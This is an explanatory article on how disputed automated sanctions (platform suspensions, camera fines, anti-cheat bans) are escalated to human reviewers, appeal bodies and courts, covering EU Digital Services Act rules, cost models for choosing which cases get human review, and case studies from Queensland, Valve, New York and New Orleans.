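# How disputed automated sanctions are escalated to human reviewers, investigators, boards and tribunals

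## What happens between an automated flag and a final decision

An automated sanction is a penalty that software imposes, or that a person imposes based on the software's output. Social media companies remove posts and close accounts this way. Welfare agencies stop benefits, traffic authorities issue fines, delivery and ride-hailing firms dismiss drivers, universities penalise students, and AI developers ban customers. Some of the people penalised dispute the decision, and the dispute may then go to a moderator, a specialist team, an outside panel or a judge. A case's escalation path is the ordered set of people and bodies that can take it up.

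Escalation paths exist because detection software makes two kinds of error. It sanctions some people who broke no rule (false positives) and misses some who did. The software typically gives each case a score, and someone at the organisation sets the score above which a sanction follows. Lowering this cut-off catches more rule-breakers but also more innocent people. At high volume, even a small error rate harms many people. If 99% of a million removals are right, about 10,000 are wrong (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*).

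Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, count a removal as wrong when it departs from the platform's own policy. A judge may ask whether the policy itself was lawful, so a court can rule against a removal that followed the policy exactly.

### Why organisations automate

Volume is the obvious reason. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, companies must send a public database a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a post or an account. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. But Maynard notes in a personal analysis of the database that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings outside the marketplace's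 scope.

Meta's figures are a better guide to social media. The company took more than 918 million moderation decisions affecting EU users between April 2024 and October 2025, or roughly 1.6 million a day, according to Commission figures in El Español's *Bruselas acusa a Meta y Tiktok de vulnerar la Ley de Servicios* (2025). At one minute per decision, the EU work alone would occupy more than 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts every day. A company of Meta's size could afford that, so volume cannot be the whole explanation, although it would have to spend a great deal to give each case just one minute of attention.

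Speed matters too, since a scam or a threat can do harm within hours. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that some moderation labels on the social network Bluesky are applied within seconds, while others take hours or days. The researchers assumed that the fast labels were automated and the slow ones were applied by people, so their study cannot prove that automation explains the difference in speed. Still, it is hard to see how a person could label posts at scale within seconds.

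Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person, while staff sample the decisions and measure their quality. They offer no data for this claim, which fits poorly with the database's 43%, although it covers only items within a defined scope. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes a related distinction between detection, which favours throughput and recall (the share of violations that the software catches), and review and appeals, which favour precision (the share of sanctions that are right). An organisation that divides the work in this way accepts some wrongful sanctions at the start and relies on review and appeals to reverse them, so any errors those stages miss remain in force.

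### Whose rules the software enforces

Platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own rules, not on reports that a post broke EU or national law (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

Some of the content in that 99% may also have been illegal, because companies' terms forbid much of what the law forbids. A platform that removes a death threat under its own rules doesn't have to work out which country's criminal code applies. The Commission also doesn't break the figure down by platform. If it calculated the figure from the database, shopping listings account for much of the total, and the share for social networks alone could differ.

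Even so, the finding means that in nearly all disputes the company wrote the rule, enforced it and hears the first appeal. An outside reviewer must first find out what the company's rule means, and the public record may not help much. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains that one of the database's seventeen categories of violation is a catch-all for unspecified breaches of a provider's terms, which a platform can select without naming the clause. This category is first on the European Commission's list of most reported violations. Someone who contests a parking fine or a stopped benefit is better placed in this one respect, because the rule is public law and a tribunal can look it up.

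### One suspension, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, Joana Pires, a beekeeper in Portugal, sells honey through a photo-sharing account with 9,000 followers. She posts a picture of a hive with the caption "Killed the old queen today. Her replacement arrives Thursday." Beekeepers do this routinely when a queen stops laying well. The platform's software classifies the caption as a violent threat and adds a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier sanctions. Joana already had strikes for two posts that the software misclassified as adverts for unlicensed medicine. The new strike puts her over the limit, and the software suspends her account.

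Her case could pass through eight stages.

| Stage | Who decides | On what material | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software, or a user who files a report | The post and signals about the account | No; it only opens a case |
| Check before the sanction | A moderator, if the platform provides for one | The post, the flag, the strike history | Yes, for the moment: the sanction goes ahead or stops |
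| Notice | Nobody; the platform informs the user | The platform's record of its decision | It contains no new ruling, but the time limit for an appeal runs from it |
| Internal appeal | The platform's staff, often with software | The record, plus whatever the user can add | The platform must act on a reversal; the user may go further |
| Investigation | An investigator, who reports to the decision-maker | Log-in data, messages, documents, interviews | No; the findings feed a decision |
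| Outside settlement body | Independent reviewers with a regulator's certificate | Submissions from the user and the platform | No |
| Standing board | A permanent panel that selects its cases | The case file, the company's answers, public comments | It depends on the board's charter |
| Court | A judge | Evidence and legal argument | Yes, subject to any further appeal |

A flag alone does not sanction Joana. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how items on Reddit flagged by users or by AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against set patterns, wait in a queue for a moderator. The EU database also separates flags from decisions, with one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether software took the decision, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026). A post can therefore have an automated flag and a human decision, but if the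 moderator merely clicks "confirm", the sanction still counts as automated in the sense used here.

Nobody checked Joana's post, because her platform sends moderators only posts with middling scores, and hers was high. Her account was then disabled under the platform's strike limit, as can happen at Meta. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, the company explained that it disables accounts at scale once they reach a set number of standard strikes or a separate limit for severe ones. Strikes at Meta expire after a year. An account can therefore be disabled because of several small decisions, and an error in any one of them may put it over the limit.

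The platform must then notify Joana. The Digital Services Act requires it to tell her, no later than the day the suspension starts, what it has restricted, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule she broke and how, and how she can seek redress. Actual notices may explain less. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 real statements from the public database, one from each of 25 platforms, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. The messages users received may also have contained more than the public entries. But if Joana's notice reads only "violence and incitement", she may not guess that the problem is the queen.

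Joana has at least six months to lodge an internal appeal, free of charge. Under Article 20 of the Act, qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to automated means alone. What the reviewer sees depends on the appeal form. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. Meta has since committed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. One sentence about bees in that box would probably settle Joana's case. Appeals succeed often enough to be worth the trouble, since platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users have appealed, by the European Commission's count. However, Agarwal and colleagues point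 out that the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tooling with the system that made the first decision, so if the fault lies in the policy, the reviewer is likely to repeat it.

Suppose the reviewer also finds that the platform's records tie Joana's account to another one, which really did threaten a local mayor, because both accounts logged in from the same phone. In the Oversight Board case, Meta also disabled other accounts that it tied to the same user. A reviewer who sees only the record will probably uphold Joana's suspension. An investigator could ask her about the phone, and would learn that she bought it second-hand in March, two months after the threats, and kept the receipt. Article 20 does not mention investigators, so the platform decides whether anyone asks her.

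Joana's platform does not ask, and it upholds the suspension. She can now turn to a dispute settlement body certified under Article 21, which is independent of both sides, but its decisions are not binding.

A standing board would be harder for Joana to reach. The Oversight Board selects its cases, and an announcement on its *Public Comments Portal* says one ground for selection is that a case raises important questions about Meta's policies. The Board's charter and bylaws do not let it take appeals from users who have lost their accounts, and it first ruled on an account ban because Meta referred the case. On a platform with a similar board, Joana would depend on the company asking for advice about beekeepers. Meta has undertaken to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless the law forbids it, but the wider principles that the Board attached to the account-ban ruling are only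 guidance.

Joana's remaining option is to sue. Article 21 preserves her right to do so "at any stage", so she could have gone to court on the day of the suspension and skipped the other steps. A judge can examine both the platform's terms and how the platform applied them, and the judgment binds both sides once any further appeal has ended. A lawsuit will rarely be worth the money for someone with a honey business and 9,000 followers.

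### Who starts the escalation

Joana started every step of her case after the suspension. The organisation can also start a step, usually because the software has low confidence in its result or the decision could have serious consequences.

In one high-stakes case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The account was close to Meta's strike limit but had not crossed it, so the at-scale system left it active. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice referred the matter to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed one abusive post and added a strike. The second review found the threats, and Meta permanently disabled the account. The Board agreed with the ban but objected that a target without such connections would have had no recourse. Here escalation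 corrected a missed violation and led to a heavier sanction, which Joana's appeal was never meant to do.

Some serious cases go outside the usual review process because Article 18 requires a hosting company to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Under Article 20, sanctioned users can appeal, and users who reported a post can also lodge a complaint if the platform leaves it up.

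Escalating uncertain cases and hearing appeals catch different mistakes. An organisation that escalates only the cases its software is uncertain about will never review the mistakes the software made confidently. Joana's case was one of these, and only she knew that anything had gone wrong. Appeals cover only the cases of people who noticed the sanction, understood it and thought a complaint worth the effort. A designer who relies on just one of these routes should know which mistakes it will predictably miss.

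### Four tests for a path

Most arguments about how good an escalation path is concern whether it corrects errors, how fast it does so, what it costs, and whether people accept the result.

They can conflict. Restoring every account on request would be quick, cheap and popular with suspended users, but it would also restore the account of the man with the bullseye pictures, so correction has to count violations that go unsanctioned as well as wrongful sanctions. A court may decide Joana's case correctly, but if it rules after the honey season, she will have lost most of what she was fighting for. Appeals take staff time from the platform and fees and effort from the user, and free appeals attract hopeless ones. Article 23 addresses this by requiring platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

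Acceptance is worth testing separately, although it is the test designers are most tempted to fold into the first, on the theory that people will accept good decisions. One participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that better detection often does nothing to make users think the platform decides better. That is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it is reason enough to ask people whether they accept the decisions. Articles 15 and 24 of the Act require platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took, with similar figures for outside settlement. Platforms do not have to report how burdensome an appeal was for the person who made it, or whether that person thought the outcome fair.

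## Choosing which cases a person checks before the sanction

The platform in Joana's case sent moderators only the posts with middling scores. That is broadly reasonable, because a person helps most where the software's score is inconclusive, but it doesn't settle how wide the middle range should be. A short calculation can settle that if someone can roughly estimate how bad the mistakes are.

### The review band

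Software flags a user, and p is the probability that this user broke a rule. The organisation can sanction the user at once, drop the case, or pay a person to look first. Let a be the cost of a wrongful sanction, b the cost of missing a violation and h the cost of a review, all in the same units. Assume for the moment that the reviewer never errs. The expected costs are then:

- sanction at once: (1 − p)a, because the user is innocent with probability 1 − p;
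- drop the case: pb;
- review: h, whatever the value of p.

Review beats dropping the case when pb > h, and it beats an immediate sanction when (1 − p)a > h. Both hold when

h/b < p < 1 − h/a

With a = 20, b = 10 and h = 1, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.95. The organisation should drop cases below the band and automatically sanction those above it. A wrongful permanent ban does more damage, so a is higher. If a = 100, the top of the band rises to 0.99.

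An organisation with no reviewers would have to choose a single cut-off, which at the first set of costs is a/(a + b), or 0.67. At that point a sanction and a dropped case each cost about 6.7 on average, so a review, which costs 1, is far better than either. If reviews cost more than 6.7 each, the band of cases sent to review would disappear. When a post stays up while it waits for a reviewer, the harm it does in the meantime counts as part of h, the cost of a review, which narrows the band for scams and threats.

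Only the ratios h/b and h/a matter, so nobody has to put a euro value on a suspended account. But somebody still has to decide whose losses count. The platform pays for the review, while the user suffers most of the harm from a wrongful sanction. If Joana's platform counted only the advertising revenue it would lose with her account, and set a at 2, the top of its band would fall to 0.50. It would then automatically suspend people who were barely more likely to be guilty than innocent, because doing so would minimise the losses it counted.

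### When most flags are wrong

If violations are rare, p can be far below 0.99 for someone flagged by a detector that is "99% accurate". People who hear that accuracy figure tend to assume that p is about 0.99 for anyone the detector flags.

If 1,000 of a million accounts (0.1%) break the rules, a detector that catches 99% of violators (its sensitivity) will flag 990 of them. If it also correctly clears 99% of innocent accounts (its specificity), it will wrongly flag the other 1% of those 999,000 accounts, or 9,990. Only 990 (9%) of the 10,980 flagged accounts are therefore violators. With the same detector, if 1% of all accounts broke the rules, about half of the flagged accounts would be violators.

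With the values above (a = 20, b = 10, h = 1), sanctioning all 10,980 accounts would do 199,800 units of harm to innocent users. On the same scale, the total would be 10,980 for reviewing them all and 9,900 for ignoring them all. Ignoring the detector is therefore narrowly the best option, because 0.09 lies just below the bottom of the band. If a missed violation counted as 20 units instead of 10, review would clearly be the best option. In practice some flags will be more doubtful than others, and an organisation that can rank them should send reviewers the ones more likely to be correct and drop the rest.

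### Reviewers who err and scores that mislead

Let f be the chance that a reviewer confirms a sanction on an innocent user, and m the chance that a reviewer clears a violator. A review now costs h + (1 − p)fa + pmb on average, and the band becomes

(h + fa) / (fa + (1 − m)b) < p < ((1 − f)a − h) / ((1 − f)a + mb)

The table gives its edges for a reviewer who makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, with b = 10 and h = 1 throughout.

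| Sanction and reviewer | Drop the case below | Sanction automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sanction (a = 20), no errors | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary sanction, 10% errors | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Permanent ban (a = 100), no errors | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Permanent ban, 10% errors | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The bottom edge moves furthest, and it moves very far for permanent bans. At p = 0.40, dropping a possible ban carries an average loss of 4, while opening a review carries one of 7.4, because the reviewer may ban an innocent user whom the organisation would otherwise have left alone. Sending more cases to a careless reviewer can therefore produce more wrongful bans. A reviewer who confirms every flag is never worth having, because the outcomes match those of automatic sanctions and the review adds h to the loss.

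Some mistakes favour the user. New York City's comptroller audited speed-camera cases that a contractor had rejected and found errors in 11.7% of the sample, according to Jalopnik's *Over 40 Percent Of NYC Speed Camera Tickets Get Thrown Out*. The auditors estimated the lost revenue at $865,500 over six weeks. The 11.7% is a share of rejections, so it isn't m.

The band also needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 97% of cases scoring 0.97 really are violations. If only 80% are, then at the ordinary costs the organisation will still sanction all of them automatically, at an average cost of 4 per case, when a review would have cost 1. Reviewers never see these high-scoring mistakes, but the organisation can check for them cheaply by also sending reviewers a random sample of cases from above the band. If the scores are calibrated, 200 such cases should contain no more than about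 ten wrongful sanctions.

Even that may miss a fault that affects only a few people. A threat detector may wrongly flag every post that beekeepers write about replacing a queen, but there are too few beekeepers for these errors to shift its overall accuracy.

### Learning to defer

The band depends on the software's uncertainty and does not account for differences between reviewers. Researchers have tried to improve on this with "learning to defer", which trains a model to decide some cases itself and pass the others to people. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, name as foundational Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), which train the classifier and the rule for passing on cases together. The classifier can then be weak on cases the reviewers handle well. A platform whose moderators read Portuguese could have its model pass on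 odd captions about queens and specialise in scam links.

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most studies pair one model with one person and learn the rule for assigning cases offline, from past cases with known answers. Members of a moderation team differ in skill, work limited hours and get tired, and some recent papers account for this. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method on experts whose availability and accuracy change over time, including a setting where an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload.

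Saketos and colleagues concentrate on the queue. In their model a language model answers each query with some level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to experts who can handle only so many at a time. Each deferred case costs the expert's time and also makes later cases wait longer. The authors add these two costs together and call the sum the marginal cost of deferral. The best policy defers a case when the expected cost of accepting a wrong answer exceeds that sum, or equivalently when the software's accuracy is below

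1 − (marginal cost of deferral) / (cost of a wrong answer)

This is the top of the review band, 1 − h/a, with a term for congestion added to h. The band should therefore narrow as the backlog grows. If a long queue raised that total from 1 to 4, the band for an ordinary sanction would shrink from 0.10–0.95 to 0.40–0.80. An organisation that keeps its cut-offs fixed through a busy week will send reviewers cases that don't justify the added delay.

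Nobody knows at the outset how accurate the software is at each level of confidence. The system learns the right answer only for cases it defers, after an expert has reviewed them. If the software happens to get a few early cases right, a confidence level can look more reliable than it is. The system then stops deferring cases at that level, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, the algorithm from Saketos and colleagues estimates the software's accuracy at the bottom of the range that the reviews so far allow. It therefore defers more cases at the start and fewer as reviews come in.

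They prove that the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies, rather than knowing them from the start, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of cases. At that rate, quadrupling the caseload about doubles the total extra loss, so the extra loss per case falls. In their test on medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up and none when they could.

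Applying these results directly to sanctions would be rash, because the model assumes that experts never err, and the test questions came from mathematics and medicine, where there is an answer key. Platforms also have information from appeals, which the model lacks. Appeals reveal some of the mistakes in cases that no person checked, but not enough to replace the random sample.

### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

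The Australian state of Queensland uses cameras with image-recognition software to find drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. People check every flag before the state issues a fine. Employees of the software's vendor look first and refer likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two staff members review each one. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

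| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

Only about 4% of the software's flags ended in a fine, which is worse than the 9% in the worked example. If the state had fined people on the flag alone, at the same cut-off, it would have issued about 2.6 million fines that its reviewers thought unjustified. The software is meant to discard photographs that almost certainly show no offence, not to decide who is fined. The auditors note that the large number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves.

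The vendor's staff looked at about 24 flags for each fine. Under the review rule, that is worthwhile if catching an offence matters more than the effort of 24 glances at a photograph, which is plausible for a driver using a phone. The Revenue Office's second check then rejected about one in six of the cases that the vendor's staff had passed. The fines include some that the state later withdrew, and we can't tell from the counts how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it filtered out.

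The transport department also runs weekly audits that compare the software's results with human assessments. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an Audit Office official told a committee that the audit results are used to train the model. This helps with the problem of learning only from deferred cases, to the extent that the audits include photographs the software discarded.

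At the same hearing, the committee's chair described a mistake that none of these checks would catch. When the cameras arrived, constituents complained to him that they had been fined for not wearing a seatbelt despite having a medical reason. They kept a doctor's letter in the glove box, which police officers had always accepted when they pulled them over, but the state now seemed to want a new form instead. This is a politician's recollection of some complaints, and the fines may have been lawful if the drivers hadn't filed the form. But a reviewer who has only a photograph can't read the letter as an officer at the roadside could. When two reviewers must agree and each wrongly confirms 10% of innocent cases, they will both wrongly confirm only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If neither can see the letter, both will make the same mistake, and adding a third reviewer won't help.

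### Player jurors in Counter-Strike

At a conference in 2018, Valve programmer John McDonald described how the company handled suspected cheating in its shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Other players acted as jurors, watching replays of the suspect in a tool called Overwatch and voting on whether to convict. At first the cases came from players' reports. Valve then added VACnet, a neural network that looked for software-assisted aiming. For each shot, it took in the weapon, the distance, the result and how the player's view moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after. It used 140 of a player's shots at a time to estimate how likely a juror was to convict.

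Jurors convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases that players reported and 80% to 95% of those that VACnet referred, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. Both groups fall within the review band under the costs used above for a permanent ban. If Valve had skipped the jury and punished everyone VACnet referred, it would have punished the 5% to 20% whom a jury would have acquitted.

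The conviction rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Valve trained VACnet on jurors' verdicts, so a high rate shows that it predicted juries well, and it would have learned their mistakes too. Some acquitted players may also have been cheats whom the replay didn't expose. All the figures come from Valve, as does the claim by McDonald (2018) that certain kinds of cheating fell by a factor of a hundred.

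Besides filtering out bad cases, the jury gave VACnet new examples to learn from. Valve kept player reports going alongside VACnet, so jurors continued to see cheats that the network had not encountered. If VACnet had chosen all the cases, jurors would have seen only the kinds of cheating it already recognised. This problem is more urgent for cheating than for seatbelts because cheaters adapt. McDonald said the conviction rate might approach 100% soon after retraining and would then fall as cheaters changed their methods.

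### Wrong fines from New York's buses

New York City also says that a person reviews every camera fine before it goes out, but in 2024 it wrongly fined thousands of drivers. The cameras, made by Hayden AI, sit behind the windscreens of buses and record vehicles that block bus lanes. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, admitted to about 3,800 mistaken tickets on two routes. According to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*, more than 870 of them went to legally parked vehicles. The rest came from a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings.

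The two groups of tickets had different causes. Some of the drivers fined during the warning period had blocked a lane, so a reviewer watching the video would have seen a real violation. To see that the fine came too early, someone had to compare the date of the ticket with the date when fines were due to start on the route, which software can do more reliably than a tired reviewer.

Legal parking zones interrupt the bus lane on East 79th Street, but nobody had programmed the system to ignore cars parked in them. An MTA spokesman said in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) that the warning period is normally used to find such glitches. That wasn't possible here because the system was already issuing fines. The reviewers at the city's Department of Transportation were therefore the last check before the ticket, and they failed to stop tickets for legally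 parked cars.

The reviewers had evidence to work with. According to the MTA, the department receives the cameras' video, images and licence plates, along with the location and time. One driver's summons included a photograph showing his car short of the line. The department declined to tell either news organisation why the reviewers missed hundreds of these cases, so the reason remains unknown. They may have lacked a correct map of the kerb, had too little time or trusted the software too much. The department also wouldn't say how many people review the more than 40,000 violations issued each day using its various cameras. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 42 eight-hour shifts a day.

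Hayden AI told Rose that the trouble "had nothing to do with the AI" and was "a configuration issue". That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring. The mistaken tickets to legally parked cars were a tiny fraction of the more than 530,000 the programme had issued since 2019, so its overall accuracy would have looked excellent even though every ticket for a car parked in one of those zones on East 79th Street was wrong.

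Errors tied to a place also affect the same people repeatedly. George Han, who lives nearby, received about a dozen tickets, including three in one day. Repeated errors also lead to larger fines, because the fine rises from $50 for a first violation to $250 for a fifth within a year, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. Han contested his tickets without much success and received apologies only after a television station covered the story.

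The fault found in New York also occurred in Alameda, California, where a transit agency wrongly sent $110 tickets to cars parked legally away from a bus stop and likewise said that staff reviewed the cases, according to the Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions*. Boston's transit agency switched on Hayden AI's cameras on 1 October 2026 and began with warnings, according to Mass Transit's *MBTA partners with Hayden AI*. A warning costs the driver nothing, so few people will dispute one, and the agency will need to check a sample itself to find its mapping errors before the fines begin.

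### How long the checks take

In New Orleans, unlike New York, an outside body has measured how carefully the reviewers work. A contractor's staff check the city's camera cases first, and police officers on overtime then approve or reject each one. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2026) found that officers reviewed 68% of the citations for 2024 within ten seconds and 23% within three. A full camera video lasts 12 seconds. The share reviewed within three seconds was 5% in 2017, so the checks had become faster since the inspectors first complained about them.

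The inspectors had no record of when an officer opened a case, so they measured the time between each officer's consecutive decisions. An officer with several browser windows open could load one case while deciding another, which would make some reviews look shorter than they were. Even so, it's hard to see how anyone could watch the video and check the vehicle, lane, date and time in three seconds.

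Police policy sets a target of 60 to 80 reviews an hour, or 45 to 60 seconds each, and supervisors check officers' rates every week. An officer can meet this target by rushing through a batch and then taking a long break. The inspectors concluded that the new controls may have limited the number of reviews per hour but did not limit how fast officers did each one.

It is unclear whether the haste led to wrongful citations. The city later dismissed about 300 of more than 300,000 citations, or roughly 0.1%, for reasons that suggest an error, such as a misread plate. The low rate may mean that the contractor's staff had already removed most of the bad cases, but it includes only errors that came to light. Police supervisors could have produced a better estimate by rechecking approved citations, but they rechecked only about 100 in the year. If 1% of all citations had been wrong, about 3,000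 people would have received a fine they didn't owe, and a random sample of 100 would still have had a 37% chance of containing no wrong citations.

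## Giving notice and taking the appeal

Once New York's reviewers had approved a mistaken ticket, only the driver could still object. One driver could do so easily because his summons included a photograph. If it had shown only a demand for $50 and the words "bus lane violation", he would have had to remember where he had parked that morning.

### What the notice must contain

To appeal, a person needs to know the rule, the act that supposedly broke it, the evidence, the part software played, where to object, and the deadline. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers most of this for online services. The table compares Article 17's minimum requirements, taken from the text that the Council of the EU published, with a notice that Joana, the suspended beekeeper, could have answered.

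| Element | Article 17's minimum | A notice Joana could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The law or contract term, and why the content breaks it | The clause on violent threats, and the words "killed the old queen" |
| Act | The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration | Permanent suspension, with links to all three posts that earned strikes |
| Evidence | The facts relied on, including whether a report prompted the decision | No user complained; the caption alone triggered the flag |
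| Automation | Whether software found the content and whether it helped decide | Software did both, and no person looked |
| Route and deadline | Clear information on internal appeal, outside settlement and courts | A link that works without logging in, and the closing date |

Article 17 requires the platform to give enough information to "reasonably allow" the user to seek redress effectively, though it does not expressly require the closing date or a copy of the evidence. Citing only "violence and incitement" probably fails that test, because Joana can't tell what she is supposed to deny. A platform could reply that its reasons need only be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Sometimes it has grounds for withholding detail, because a spammer who learns which signal exposed him will avoid it next time. But quoting Joana's own caption to her reveals nothing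 she doesn't know. The argument for secrecy is stronger for log-in data that ties her account to someone else's.

The platform must name the person who reported a post only where this is strictly necessary. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, reads this as depending on whether the user needs the name to mount a defence. A user accused of infringing a trademark has to know who claims to own it, but one accused of posting a sexual image can argue that the picture isn't explicit without knowing who complained.

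Some users receive no notice. A platform doesn't have to send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if it is carrying out certain formal orders from a public authority (which come with their own explanation), or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The last exception is meant for spam bots. But if the software mistakes a small trader for a spammer, the platform wrongly applies the exception and doesn't send her the explanation that would have revealed the mistake. Husovec notes that a user can appeal internally even without a statement of reasons. The six-month window opens only when the platform informs the user, so the trader wouldn't be out of time. But she would first have to discover the restriction herself, which is difficult if the platform has only shown her posts to fewer people.

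The rights also differ by company and by sanction. Article 17, which requires platforms to give reasons, binds every hosting service, but Article 20, which requires an internal appeal, exempts most small firms. A user banned from a small forum is therefore entitled to reasons but not to an internal appeal. Husovec reads both articles as usually excluding warning labels. People whose reports a platform rejects can appeal under Article 20, but Article 16 expressly entitles them only to the decision and information about redress, not to reasons. Husovec argues that platforms should give them reasons anyway, since an unexplained refusal is hard to contest.

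### Meta's appeal form

A good notice is of limited use if the user can't reply to it. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, in part over how Facebook and Instagram handled appeals. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, cooperated in the investigation and referred dozens of user complaints to it. On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached its duty to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected that the appeal forms seemed to leave no room for reasons or evidence. Such forms would be hard to reconcile with Article 20, which requires a system that will "enable and facilitate" precise and well-supported complaints.

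Meta denied any breach, saying it had changed its reporting and appeal tools since the Act came into force and was confident they complied. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could exceed €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Most of the commitments concern reports of illegal content, apart from the text box and the three attachments for appeals. According to The Brussels Times, users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20, and Meta will remove prompts urging them to consult a lawyer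 first.

Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's own rules. The distinction also matters for appeals, because Article 20 gives a right of appeal to people who have "submitted a notice", and the notices that Article 16 describes concern illegal content. If a confusing menu leads someone to report a breach of Meta's rules instead, they may have no legal right to appeal when Meta leaves the post up.

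The AZB's *Meta Simplifies Illegal Content Reporting and Appeals in EU* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had agreed to the changes "following constructive engagement with the Commission". The proceedings on these points ended without a finding of infringement or a fine, but news reports disagree about when. TechCentral.ie reported that the Commission would close them once Meta had made the changes, whereas The Brussels Times reported that it had already adopted two closing decisions. tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES* supports the earlier date. Meta could still face a penalty if it misses the deadline, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*.

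The outcome helps Meta's users but is less useful as a precedent. Another platform with no text box could still argue that its form complies, although it now knows the Commission's view. The remedy was also slow, with a deadline 35 months after the proceedings opened.

An appeal without reasons can still succeed if the second reviewer recognises a beehive, but Joana can't use one to explain that her phone was second-hand. If the share of Meta's decisions reversed on appeal rises after the text box is introduced, that will be some evidence that reviewers had been missing errors because users couldn't explain them. The comparison will be rough, because the new form may also change who appeals.

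The three-file limit may be tight for suspended accounts. Joana's suspension is based on three posts, so if she submitted one document about each, she couldn't include the receipt for the phone.

### Whether the sanction stands in the meantime

Neither Article 17 nor Article 20 suspends a sanction during an appeal, so Joana's account can stay closed while she waits. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely" manner and reverse an error "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days for an internal appeal.

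Whether it should stay closed depends on the cost of each extra day. Let q be the share of appellants who broke no rule, c the daily cost of keeping a wrongful sanction in place, and d the daily cost of letting a violator carry on. Pausing the sanction is better when

qc > (1 − q)d

Platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that EU users appeal. If roughly the same share of appellants are innocent, pausing a sanction during an appeal is worthwhile when a day of wrongful sanction does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a day of continued violation. An automatic pause would also attract appeals from people who only want the extra time. If they added 200 hopeless appeals to every 100 existing ones, the innocent share would fall to 10%, and a day of wrongful sanction would have to do more than nine times as much harm as a day of continued violation.

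The answer varies with the sanction. A city can collect a disputed fine later, so it loses little by waiting. A family whose benefit is stopped may lose its home before back payment arrives, which makes c very large, while the agency risks only the payments it can't recover. For a credible death threat, d is so high that the account should stay closed.

The platform can also pause part of a sanction. It could hide the hive photograph and block new posts but let Joana answer customers who have already ordered honey. It could also leave disputed strikes out of the total until someone decides the appeal. The same applies to fines that rise with each violation. If disputed bus-lane tickets count at once, a driver may pay $250 for a fifth violation even though two of the first four were mistakes.

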